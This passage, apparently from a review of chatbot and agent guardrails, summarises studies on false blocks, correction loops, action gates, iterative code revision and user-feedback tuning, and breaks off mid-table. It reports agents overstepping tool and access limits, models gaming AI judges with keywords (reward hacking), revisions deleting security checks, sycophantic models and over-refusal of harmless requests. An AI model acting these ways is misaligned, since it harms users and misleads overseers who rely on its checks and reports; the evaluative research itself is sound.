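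The researchers aren't sure why false alarms have this wider effect. People may notice them more than misses, but these students saw a cue before every image in the cued rounds and learned after each one whether they had been right. Alternatively, people may fear missing something more than raising a false alarm, so any doubt about the system would make them stop relying on it when it raises no alarm.

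*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) found the same pattern in participants' behaviour but not in their subjective estimates, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the change in behaviour.

A chatbot's false block resembles a false alarm, and an answer that passes the guardrail resembles an alarm staying silent. If the alarm results applied directly to chatbots, false blocks would make users doubt the answers they do receive. Nahar and colleagues found no sign of this, but they asked people how accurate the answers seemed and didn't observe whether anyone checked them.

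Chatbot users also differ from the participants in the alarm studies. An operator can ignore a false alarm, but a false block leaves a chatbot user without an answer. The participants found out about both false alarms and misses, while chatbot users notice false blocks but seldom learn about misses, because the harm often falls on someone else. In the earlier example, 9% of the strict guardrail's blocks were correct across all users, but for someone who never sends a harmful request, every block is wrong. Even the alarm that gave 32 false alarms was right 40 of the 72 times it sounded.

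The alarm research applies most directly when the user makes the final decision, as with the permission prompts that Claude Code users stopped reading. If the health assistant attached a warning to every answer about medicines, users would probably learn to skip it too.

### A trial of Woebot

Woebot is a chatbot that guides people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of two versions of it. In October 2023, the researchers recruited 160 adults in the United States, who used Woebot for two weeks. Of these, 81 used a version in which a language model wrote some of the replies, and 79 used a version that followed fixed rules.

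Woebot Health, the company behind Woebot, placed several guardrails around the language model. One classifier screened messages for signs that users might harm themselves or others, kept those messages from the model and offered helplines. Another caught off-topic messages so that Woebot could return to the exercise. The prompt included instructions not to diagnose or give medical advice, and filters checked the model's replies before users saw them.

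Users were about equally satisfied with the generative version of Woebot (an average of 23.5 on a scale from 8 to 32) and the rules-based one (24). By the end, they also felt an equally strong bond with both. People used the generative version on slightly more days (10 compared with 9) but had fewer exchanges with it (267 compared with 342). They may have found it less engaging, or it may have understood them sooner. Users confirmed that its summaries of their problems were right 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the rules-based version.

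The study team reviewed all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the rules on advice, diagnosis, offensive language or off-topic questions, but they did find four undesirable replies. One told a hungover user that drinking too much can mean "having a good time and creating memories". The other three were in Spanish. The paper describes these three as a "guardrail break" when discussing its limitations, although it reports no failures in its results.

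Finding no failures in 2,207 replies doesn't rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.14% (roughly 3 / 2,207). At that rate, the health assistant would send nearly 140 bad replies a day.

The trial can't show how the guardrails affected trust, because nobody used the language model without them and both versions had the classifier for dangerous messages. It was also too small to establish that people liked the two versions equally. The classifier flagged at least one message from roughly a fifth of participants, but the researchers don't report how many of those flags were mistakes. Woebot Health paid for the trial and employed all the researchers.

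The researchers didn't ask users whether they had noticed the guardrails. Most would have had little to notice, since the filters were meant to stop bad replies before anyone saw them. Users could hardly tell which version they had. In the generative group, 66% identified their version correctly, compared with 34% in the rules-based group, which suggests that about two-thirds of each group believed they had the generative version.

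### A tutor that withholds the answer

Some guardrails withhold information for the user's benefit. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) point out that a good mentor puts a person's growth ahead of immediate results, whereas current AI systems give complete answers at once and refuse only for safety reasons. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested a tutor that behaves more like a mentor. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025.

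Nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey took part in the autumn of 2023, and the main analysis covers 839 of them. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, they reviewed a topic, practised on a set of problems and then took an exam without help. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of help during practice. Some students had only their books and notes. Others also had either GPT Base, a chatbot running on GPT-4 that would solve the problems for them, or GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had instructions to give hints and never a full solution.

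| Help during practice | Students | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 320 | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 242 | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 277 | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The scores for the two chatbots are estimates that adjust for differences such as students' previous grades. Compared with books and notes, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127%, and its guardrail prevented the harm to exam scores but produced no detectable improvement in them.

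Bastani and colleagues think that students used GPT Base as a crutch. The students' first message usually repeated the problem or asked for the answer, although GPT Base's answers were right only about half the time. Errors in its reasoning lowered practice scores but had no clear effect on scores for the matching exam questions, which suggests that students had copied the solutions without learning the method. Students using GPT Tutor sent more messages and increasingly tried their own answers.

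The trial doesn't isolate the effect of withholding answers, because GPT Tutor's prompt also improved its help by including the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes. The study took place at one school with a model from 2023. Students took each exam straight after practising, so the results don't show what they remembered months later. Three programmes at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School funded the work. One of the researchers, a maths teacher who had led the department at the school, oversaw the exercises, but independent graders marked the exams.

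Students didn't notice how the guardrail had helped them. Those who used GPT Base did worse in the exam but didn't think they had learned less or performed worse. Those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better than they had. The researchers also asked how many minutes of exam time students would give up for the AI's help. Compared with students who used only books and notes, GPT Base users offered about two minutes more and GPT Tutor users nearly four.

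A survey would therefore have given the school no reason to worry about GPT Base. It would also have shown that students valued the stricter chatbot more, even though it had instructions never to give them a full solution. Unlike a bare refusal, its hints gave them something to do next. Surveys could mislead the operator of the health assistant in the same way. To find out whether the guardrail helps people, the operator would need to measure something they can't judge for themselves, such as whether users who described symptoms of a heart attack got medical care in time.

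## Sending a blocked output back to the model for revision

A correction loop gives the model another chance before the user sees anything. It works like this:

1. The model writes a draft answer or proposes an action.
2. A checker accepts or rejects it.
3. If the checker accepts it, the system releases the answer or carries out the action.
4. If the checker rejects it, the system returns it to the model, usually with reasons. The model revises it, and the revision goes back to step 2.
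5. After a set number of rejections, the system gives up and refuses, uses a fallback or hands over to a person.

*CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) applies such a loop to patients' medical questions. A small language model first sorts the question by type of risk and checks for signs of vulnerability, such as pregnancy. If important information is missing, it can send the patient multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o-mini then writes an answer under instructions that fit the risk, such as not to prescribe. Two evaluators score the draft from 1 to 5, one for clinical danger and the other for false or unsupported claims.

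The system releases the answer only if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise, GPT-4o-mini revises it using the evaluators' feedback, up to three times. After that, the system blocks the answer and advises the patient to see a professional. The paper's printed algorithm never scores the third revision, so anyone copying it should add a final check.

In one demonstration, the researchers planted a draft claiming that 87% of people lack vitamin D. The revision dropped the statistic and explained that the need for supplements depends on the person.

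A guardrail can give an agent very specific reasons for blocking an action. The guardrail in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) returns messages such as "Missing required parameter user_id". If the agent uses up its retries, the guardrail blocks the action permanently and alerts a person, who receives the whole history.

### How retries change the errors

Suppose half of a model's drafts on a difficult topic are unsafe, and the checker misses 10% of unsafe drafts and rejects 10% of safe ones. On the first try, the checker releases safe answers to 45% of requests (0.5 × 0.9) and unsafe answers to 5% (0.5 × 0.1), and blocks the other 50%. If the model then writes a new draft for each blocked one, and the chances of an unsafe draft and of a checker error stay the same, the second try releases safe answers to another 22.5% of requests and unsafe answers to another 2.5%. The third adds 11.25% and 1.25%.

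| Loop | Safe answers released | Unsafe answers released | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Three independent tries | 78.75% | 8.75% | 12.5% |
| Three tries, and feedback cuts unsafe revisions to 20% | 90.4% | 6.3% | 3.4% |
| Three tries, and the checker misses 40% of unsafe revisions | 75.4% | 18.5% | 6.1% |

Retries make the system more useful but also let more unsafe answers through. With independent tries, 10% of released answers are unsafe, the same share as with one try. Good feedback lowers that share to about 6.5%, but it can't reduce the number of unsafe answers below the original 5% of requests, because the system never revises answers that passed the first time. In the last row, the revisions are no safer than the first drafts but the checker passes them more often, so the system releases more than three times as many unsafe answers as with one try.

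Retries are seldom independent in practice. A checker that rejects a harmless answer because it mentions an overdose will probably reject the next version too, so retries correct fewer false blocks than this calculation suggests. Retries can also let more unsafe answers through. Suppose the health assistant's guardrail checks drafts, the 100 harmful requests a day produce unsafe drafts on every try, and each check independently misses 5% of them. Allowing one try per request would release five unsafe answers a day, while allowing three would release about 14. An operator could therefore allow retries for questions about rashes but not for questions about poisons.

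### Whether feedback improves the drafts

CareGuardAI released answers to between 98.7% and 99.8% of the questions in three test sets. Plain GPT-4o-mini met the same release thresholds on 60% to 86.7%. Revision can't explain much of this difference, because the system revised at most 1.1% of its answers in any set. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the instructions that GPT-4o-mini received before writing. On one set of 466 questions, these instructions cut the share of answers with unsafe medical advice from 19.7% to 2.8%.

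Nasarian and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, but the results provide little evidence about the revision loop. Without the initial instructions, the system blocked 61% of its answers on one test set and revised none of them, so it is unknown whether revision would have fixed them. Without the check for clinical danger, the share of answers revised rose from 0.5% to 60.5%. This increase is hard to explain, since an answer with fewer conditions to meet should need fewer revisions.

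The high release rates also measure only whether answers satisfied the evaluators that decided what to release. The evaluator for false claims was only moderately accurate, with an AUROC of 0.77 in a separate test. An answer can also pass without being very useful. In another demonstration, a parent asked what to give a child with a fever of 101°F. The planted draft gave doses of two medicines. The revision told the parent to consult a professional and explained that the right medicine depends on the child's age and weight, but didn't ask for either. Nasarian and colleagues acknowledge that the system may send people with low-risk questions to a doctor unnecessarily.

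Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, compared revision with and without feedback, using a product from their own company, Responsible AI Labs. They collected 4,276 answers from four models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and scored them on eight qualities, such as safety, privacy and transparency. Of these answers, 426 scored below 7 out of 10 overall. The researchers tried to repair each one in three ways, with up to three rounds:

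| Method | Passed, counting all eight qualities | Passed, counting five qualities | Usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model starts again without feedback | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 |
| Same model revises with feedback | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 |
| Separate safety-tuned model rewrites with feedback | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The five-quality column leaves out transparency, accountability and inclusivity, on which more than 80% of all answers fell short.

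The best estimate of what feedback adds is about 11 percentage points on all eight qualities, based on the two methods that used the same model. If every round had the same chance of success, feedback would have raised that chance from about 20% to 27%. The paper emphasises the much larger gap between 49.1% and 96.9%, but the methods in that comparison differ in model as well as feedback. The separate model also made the answers 22.3% less useful than the originals, as rated by a GPT-5.2 judge.

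Only 0.9% of all the answers fell short on safety, so most of these failures were of other kinds. The system that gave the feedback also decided whether the revision passed, as in CareGuardAI. Even by that system's scores, 21 of the 169 answers that the original models failed to repair with feedback got worse.

### Revising an agent's actions

When an agent's action is blocked, a good revision finds a safe way to finish the task. Verma and colleagues tested whether agents could do this on 400 tasks with each of the four models. Without a guardrail, the agents carried out unsafe actions in 10.6% of runs. Checking actions beforehand reduced this to 7.7%, and letting agents revise blocked plans reduced it to 7.1%. The second drop could easily be due to chance, because agents revised a plan only 31 times. None of those revisions led to a different unsafe action, and the agents completed about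 as many tasks as before.

Other tests suggest that agents often give up after a block. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail for coding agents. Reviewers found that it prevented an abnormal action in 129 runs, and that the agent still finished all the harmless work in 100 of them. Across the whole test, the guardrail caused agents to leave harmless work undone in 55 runs, including 26 in which it had prevented no abnormal action.

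In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) gave an agent 45 computer tasks, each with a tempting unsafe shortcut and a safe alternative. Without a guardrail, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With the strongest guardrail they tested, unsafe completions fell to 15, but safe completions stayed at 28.

### Predicting harm before an agent acts

Some actions look harmless but cause trouble several steps later. A guardrail can try to catch these by having a model predict each action's consequences. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three arrangements in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. In the first, agents had no predictions. In the second, they could request a prediction and were free to ignore it. In the third, a gate used predictions to block risky actions and returned them with feedback, and the agent had to submit a revision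 for a new check. In the main tests, the same model acted as both agent and predictor.

On digital office tasks, the safety score falls when an agent oversteps its limits on tools, files or sharing information. The completion score gives partial credit for unfinished work. Both run from 0 to 100:

| Model | Safety: no predictions | Safety: advice | Safety: gate | Completion: no predictions | Completion: advice | Completion: gate |
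|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Advice lowered safety for two of the four models. The gate raised safety for all four, but completion fell by 8.4 points for GLM and 4.7 points for GPT-5.6 Terra. Completion barely changed for the other two. Using the gate took about 6.3 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process) as working without predictions.

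Some of these differences are small enough to be noise. Zhao and colleagues ran Qwen without predictions three times, for comparison with different predictors, and its safety score ranged from 76.8 to 78.8, a spread of 2 points. GLM's loss of 1.9 points from advice is smaller than that spread, and Gemini's gain of 2.7 from the gate is only slightly larger. Qwen's loss from advice is more convincing, because Qwen also lost 5.9 and 4.8 points when other models supplied the predictions.

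The researchers' records suggest why advice could do harm. Agents asked for a prediction in 25% to 47% of the office tasks and usually changed their next action, but at most 20% of the recorded changes turned an unsafe action into a safe one. Some agents treated a prediction of zero risk as permission to go ahead. One filed a compliance report after such a prediction, and the evaluator judged that the agent had broken an access rule.

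The gate did worse on simulated household tasks, where the researchers measured how often agents finished a task and how often they finished it with confirmed safety:

| Model | Finished safely: no predictions | Finished safely: advice | Finished safely: gate | Finished: no predictions | Finished: advice | Finished: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% | 77.6% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
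| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% | 96.2% | 96.8% | 92.6% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% | 98.7% | 96.6% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% | 97.5% | 95.0% | 94.0% |

Only Gemini finished more tasks safely with the gate than without it. These results are noisy too. GPT-5.6 Terra never requested a prediction in these tasks, yet its safe completion rate was 5.5 points lower when advice was available.

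One household case shows how a revision loop can let through an action it has already blocked. An agent proposed pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip, but the simulation didn't allow that. The agent proposed pouring again. The danger hadn't changed, but this time the predictor estimated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, so the agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

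Zhao and colleagues corrupted the feedback to test whether agents used its content. In one version, the gate still blocked actions the predictor flagged as risky, but the agent received an irrelevant explanation, such as a remark that the workspace contained several folders. Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. GLM's scores moved in the same directions, whereas Gemini's fell on both measures. For Qwen and GLM, blocking alone seems to have kept the agents safe, and accurate explanations mainly helped them finish the work.

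Another version reversed the predictions, so the gate blocked actions predicted to be safe and allowed those predicted to be risky. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, but its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini scored 100 for safety but only 4.7 for completion, and an agent that gets so little done has few chances to break a rule.

The researchers also tried each action in a separate copy of the environment and reported what happened instead of a prediction. This raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 with normal feedback to 82.4 and slightly improved its completion score. It made little difference to the safety of Qwen or GLM. Accurate feedback on one action doesn't ensure that the agent will act safely later in the task.

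### Asking the user before acting

An agent can also pause and ask the user, who often knows something that neither the model nor the checker does. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that send e-mails, make bookings and buy things. They work for Wajo AI, which makes Fo, one of the assistants tested. They compared Fo with three models that had the same tools but only a one-sentence instruction.

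The tests ran in a simulated world, with another model playing the user. Some tasks contained traps, such as a user who could say "see what Dana thinks" about a draft without having approved sending it. Each trap had a matching task in which the user did want the assistant to act.

| Assistant | Trap runs with a violation | Errands completed | User replies per trap run | User replies per matching run |
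|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 41% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25% | 64% | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28% | 51% | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Fo without guardrails | 12% | 70% | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Fo | 6% | 71% | 0.82 | 0.42 |

In the paper, "trust" means the share of trap runs without a violation, so Fo's 94% trust rate describes the assistant's behaviour. No real person used the assistants, and the study doesn't show whether anyone would trust Fo more.

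Most of Fo's advantage over the plain models came from what Wajo had added besides the guardrails, such as its own instructions. Adding the guardrails raised the trust rate by 6.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 13.9, so they may have had no effect on it. With the guardrails, Fo still tried to send many of the same unwanted e-mails, but a guardrail held them until the user answered.

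Fo needed 82 user replies per 100 trap runs, compared with 23 to 50 for the plain models. These counts are rough because the simulated user also replied to progress reports. The simulated user was more attentive than many people would be, and a real user who gets too many questions from Fo might stop reading them, as Claude Code's users did with permission prompts.

A separate guardrail removed private details from messages without asking. In most of the messages it changed, it removed something the user had wanted to share, such as travel dates or a property's address. The graders didn't count any of these mistaken removals as failures, but some recipients lacked information they needed. Olieslagers and colleagues found the removals by reading the transcripts. An operator who looked only at completion rates would have missed them.

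### When repeated revision makes output less safe

Some of the clearest evidence that revision can do harm comes from code, where each change can remove an existing protection. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten programs that had passed security reviews. They asked GPT-4o to improve each one ten times in a row, using four kinds of request. The programs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the early rounds and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten.

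| Request | Vulnerabilities found | Critical ones |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make it faster | 124 | 37 |
| Make it better | 67 | 14 |
| Make it more secure | 38 | 7 |

In one program, a request for speed led GPT-4o to remove a memory-safety check in the first round. Requests for better security did the least damage, and 27% of those rounds improved security overall, mostly within the first three rounds. In later rounds, the model often cancelled these gains by adding complicated protections with subtle flaws.

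The paper's main figure is a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. The baseline is unclear, because the original programs were supposed to have none. Unlike in a correction loop, nobody checked the code between rounds or told the model what was wrong. The experiment shows what can happen when a model keeps changing code that may already be good enough.

In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with other programs. After ten rounds of revision with GPT-4o, 43.7% of the programs had more vulnerabilities than at the start. When the model was asked to improve security, the figure was 28.6%. They then tested other models, counting only serious vulnerabilities. These increased in 10.5% of programs with GPT-5 Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. The average number per program rose slightly with GPT-5 Nano, barely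 changed with Claude and fell slightly with DeepSeek. Revision can therefore harm some programs even when it doesn't make code worse on average. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) also reports that refinement improved security overall but sometimes introduced new weaknesses.

Adding a scanner solved only part of the problem. Chen and colleagues used one to reject any revision by GPT-5 Nano that introduced a known type of serious vulnerability. No program ended with more of these than it had started with. But a separate reviewer, Claude Opus 4.5, found that hidden security problems had increased in 20.8% of the programs, compared with 12.5% without the scanner. If each method ran 96 times, as in the main experiment, that is 20 programs against 12, which could be chance. Still, the scanner clearly didn't prevent the hidden problems.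 In one example, the model deleted a function that checked users' input when asked to simplify the code, and the scanner found nothing wrong with what was left.

A model can also learn to raise its score from a checker without improving its output. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) calls this reward hacking and detects it by comparing a checker's scores for essays with human ratings of the same essays. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop in which an AI judge favoured certain keywords. The system being judged began adding standard phrases full of those keywords to every explanation, and its score rose although the explanations were no better. Similarly, a health assistant could learn that adding "consult a professional" gets a dangerous dose past the checker. To detect this, the operator would need clinicians, or a second checker that never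 gives the model feedback, to review a sample of the revised answers.

Chen and colleagues also built a system that lists the parts of a program that matter for security and rejects revisions that remove them, break tests, change too much at once or add known vulnerabilities. If all the retries fail, it keeps the last accepted version. It also turns repeated failures into written advice for later attempts, such as not to delete functions that validate input. With that advice, 53% of rejected revisions led to a successful retry, compared with 23% without it. Hidden problems increased in only 2.1% of programs, but the system completed 77% of the requested changes, while the model without these checks completed all of them.

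## Using users' feedback to adjust the guardrail

The checker in a correction loop can flag to the model that a draft broke a rule, but it often has no information about what the user needed. Users can supply that information during a conversation or through ratings and reports that lead developers to change the guardrail for everyone.

### Correcting the system during a conversation

People may trust a system more once they learn to correct it. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 people who turned to systems such as ChatGPT and Claude for emotional support at least once a week. For two weeks, participants wrote diary entries about their conversations and could upload the chats. They then gave interviews of up to 75 minutes.

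Seventeen participants described learning to shape the system's answers as their trust developed. They replied with corrections, gave star ratings, asked the system to remember a change or rewrote their standing instructions. One trusted the answers a bit more "because I've told the AI how to respond to me". Twenty-one participants stressed their control over the conversation, and most said they judged for themselves whether an answer was valid.

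The study by Volpato and colleagues can't establish that shaping a chatbot's answers caused participants to trust it. The researchers recruited only regular users, so people who had tried correcting a chatbot and given up were missing. Half of the participants also worried about sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users too much or flatter them.

Whether this kind of trust is warranted depends on what the corrections change. If the parent tells the health assistant that the child weighs twelve kilograms, the assistant can judge the risk better, and the parent has good reason to trust the new answer more. If another user tells it to stop adding warnings, the answers will suit that user better without being more accurate. Both would feel in control. Users can tell whether an answer has the tone and length they asked for, but usually not whether its medical advice is right. An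 operator could test for overtrust by comparing users who have customised the assistant with users who haven't. If the first group trusts it more but gets no more correct answers, customising has made their trust less calibrated.

Users can also misjudge whether a correction had any effect. A generative system can answer the same question differently each time, so an answer that gets better after a correction may have improved by chance. In *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026) looked back at four of their own lab studies of in-car assistants and image generators. They list feedback and trust among five problems that this variability creates or worsens, and recommend making feedback easier to interpret. The health assistant could do that by stating what it changed, for example "I've redone this for a child of twelve kilograms".

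### What people do after a refusal

*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) describes how people who had sought mental health support from chatbots reacted to refusals. Some came to accept a refusal later, including one who decided that the chatbot was "just a machine trying to be safe". Another switched from ChatGPT to Gemini, and some abandoned the system. Clinicians who took part noticed that chatbots had no way to repair the relationship after a refusal, as a therapist would try to do. Participants suggested that the chatbot could check in afterwards instead of ending the conversation.

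Other users start to censor themselves. Gao, Chen, Lee and colleagues at the University of Chicago analysed more than a thousand Reddit posts about moderation in generative AI tools. Fiction writers complained that filters blocked violence in historical and fantasy stories. One user was "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings" and ended up not using the tool. People who post about moderation are probably more annoyed by it than most users. Neither interviews nor Reddit posts can show how common each reaction is.

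Logs can show how often people try again, but not why. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), a pilot study of conversations with language models, 61.5% of conversations continued after the first exchange. Participants reported a failure in 30.0% of these longer conversations, compared with 12.0% of those that ended after one exchange. A longer conversation may therefore indicate a problem, although these figures cover all kinds of failure, not only refusals. Ratings can also hide problems. One participant needed 16 follow-up messages and found the answers inaccurate "about 10% of the time", but still rated the conversation 4 out of 5.

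If someone rephrases a blocked question and then gets an answer, the first block may have been a mistake, or the person may have found a way around the guardrail. The log looks the same in both cases, so an operator can use these exchanges to choose cases for review but shouldn't automatically count them as false blocks.

### Turning reports into a new rule

In a well-run deployment loop, the operator collects reports of false blocks and misses, checks which are right, edits the rule, and tests the new version on cases not used in the edit. The operator then releases it gradually and watches for problems.

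*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's system for its customer-facing agents, which includes all of these steps. A classifier compares each message with a written list of what the agent may do, so Uber can change the guardrail by editing the list, without retraining the classifier. To find errors in live traffic, a stronger model labels a sample of messages without seeing the guardrail's decisions. Independent reviewers settle disagreements between the two models and also check a sample of the agreements, since both models could make the same mistake.

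A separate program groups the errors and drafts a new version of the list, but it can't change the labels or approve its own draft. The draft has to pass tests on clear-cut cases, attacks and real traffic, none of which include the cases that prompted the change. After a person approves it, the draft runs in shadow mode, checking live messages without affecting anyone. Uber then enforces it for a limited share of traffic and restores the old list if results get worse.

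*Lattice* (Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the work. It starts with 100 conversations labelled harmful or harmless. A language model writes a set of rules and tests them on simulated versions of the conversations. It then narrows rules that caused false blocks, broadens rules that missed harmful conversations, and adds or deletes others. The system keeps a new set only if its F1 score is at least as high as the best so far. In the main experiment, the number of rules fell from 23 to six. The process took 46 minutes and cost about $20.

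Both papers give enough detail to compare the two kinds of error before and after revision. Broadhurst and colleagues report precision and catch rates, but half of their conversations were harmful, so the false-block rates follow from those figures:

| Guardrail | Version and test | Harmless messages blocked | Messages wrongly let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona Guardrail | Original list | 4.8% | 11.5% |
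| Persona Guardrail | After one revision, new messages | 2.7% | 5.1% |
| Persona Guardrail | After two revisions, new messages | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Lattice | Original rules | about 35% | 6% |
| Lattice | Final rules, same conversations | about 9% | 4% |
| Lattice | Final rules, new conversations | about 10% | 7% |

The first revision of Uber's list reduced both errors. The second seems to have increased false blocks while reducing the other error. But each version was tested on a different third of the test messages, and the rise in false blocks, about 13 messages instead of 9, could easily be chance.

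Most of Uber's improvement also had little to do with harmful requests. The guardrail is supposed to reject anything outside an agent's job, such as asking a banking agent to book a flight, and Pal and colleagues count each failure to do so as a miss. On the full test set, one revision cut misses from 99 to 47. The catch rate rose from 83.3% to 93.5% for out-of-scope requests but only from 96.8% to 97.0% for attacks, so almost all of the 52 eliminated misses were out-of-scope requests. The health assistant would gain less from such a list, because the parent and the poisoner both ask about medicines, which are within its scope.

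When Pal and colleagues added a list of forbidden requests to the revised one, misses fell further, from 4.7% to 2.0%, but false blocks rose from 3.6% to 8.2%. Uber reports false blocks below 1% and misses below 2% in production.

Broadhurst and colleagues measured Lattice's large drop in false blocks on the same 100 conversations that shaped its rules. Its final rates on new conversations are only slightly worse, which suggests that the rules generalise, but they don't report the starting rates on those conversations. A false-block rate of 10% would also be far too high for the health assistant, which would turn away about 10,000 harmless requests a day if the rate held on its traffic.

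After launch, Lattice looks for gaps without asking users. It runs a general safety check alongside its own rules and investigates conversations that only the general check flags. In a test on 100 conversations about ethics, it found eight gaps, generated 24 variations and made five changes, which raised the F1 score from 86% to 93%. This method puts much more effort into finding misses than false blocks, because a harmless conversation that Lattice's own rules block never counts as a gap, though it can still find false blocks among the variations. The F1 score alone doesn't show whether the changes caused more false blocks. The paper describes a check on held-out data, but its printed algorithm scores the new rules on the same conversations that prompted them.

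### How many reports should change a rule

One mistaken report shouldn't change the answers that thousands of people receive. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) turns reports into general rules in plain language, such as one allowing people in confidential jobs to share public information, and counts how many later cases support or contradict each rule. A rule can influence decisions only once there is enough evidence that it is reliable.

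The test uses a cautious estimate of the rule's accuracy, a value that the true accuracy exceeds with 95% probability. When s cases support a rule and none contradict it, the estimate is

Confidence = 0.05^(1 / (s + 1))

A rule scores 0.22 with one supporting case, 0.549 with four and 0.61 with five. With the threshold at 0.55, a rule takes effect after five supporting cases, or about seven if one case contradicts it. Simple accuracy would be 100% after one supporting case or fifty, so it can't distinguish a lucky guess from a well-tested rule.

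Some general rules are right in most cases but wrong in a few similar ones. For example, sharing information with a co-worker is usually fine, but not when it concerns a client's insurance and the co-worker has no need to know. When similar cases have different correct answers, LiSA adds narrower rules for each group. When all the reports were accurate, removing these rules lowered performance more than removing the confidence test did.

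Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on three sets of privacy and safety decisions over five to ten simulated days. At the end of each day, the system received the correct answer for every case it had got wrong. Its average macro-F1, which gives equal weight to allowing and refusing correctly, rose from 0.818 to 0.962. When the researchers reversed 20% of the reported answers at random, the average still reached 0.917, compared with 0.854 without the confidence test. They don't report false blocks and misses separately.

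This simulation is easier than real use because LiSA received a report of every mistake, including every miss, and the errors in those reports were random. Real reports tend to be wrong or incomplete in the same direction. If five people with harmful requests complained about being blocked, the confidence test might count their complaints as agreeing evidence and accept a bad rule. The system allows a higher threshold for rules that permit things than for rules that forbid them, which could help, but Kim and colleagues didn't show that this controls the balance between the two errors.

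### Why complaints lead to a looser guardrail

Users notice false blocks but seldom notice harmful content the guardrail misses, and someone who got what they asked for has no reason to report it. Ratings are also biased toward a looser guardrail, since participants in Zheng and colleagues' study preferred full answers even when they had a malicious motive.

Suppose that one in ten people blocked by the health assistant complains, whatever they wanted, and that nobody reports a miss. The table adds two looser settings to the strict and milder guardrails from earlier. The last column counts each false block as 1 and each miss as 99, one of the ratios used earlier to set a threshold:

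| Setting | Harmless requests blocked a day | Harmful requests answered a day | Complaints a day | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 999 | 5 | 109 | 1,494 |
| Milder | 200 | 10 | 29 | 1,190 |
| Loose | 50 | 30 | 12 | 3,020 |
| Off | 0 | 100 | 0 | 9,900 |

The first loosening reduces both complaints and total cost, so the complaints reflected a real problem. The second reduces complaints again but more than doubles total cost. An operator who looked only at complaints would see each loosening as an improvement, even the removal of the guardrail.

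Checking each complaint carefully would not prevent this, because the five misses are never among the complaints. At the strict setting, about 100 of the 109 complaints would come from people with harmless requests, and staff would be right to uphold them.

### Training a model on what users like

The same bias can enter a model's training. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it had become "overly flattering or agreeable". According to *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), the company acknowledged that optimising for short-term satisfaction had produced supportive but insincere answers.

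Meta has published a more detailed account of what happens when a company trains a chatbot on users' reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart, or "love", reactions that people can add to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart, and then trained versions of a Llama 3 model to score well on it. Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety also took part in the training. The three versions differed only in how much weight the hearts received:

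| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
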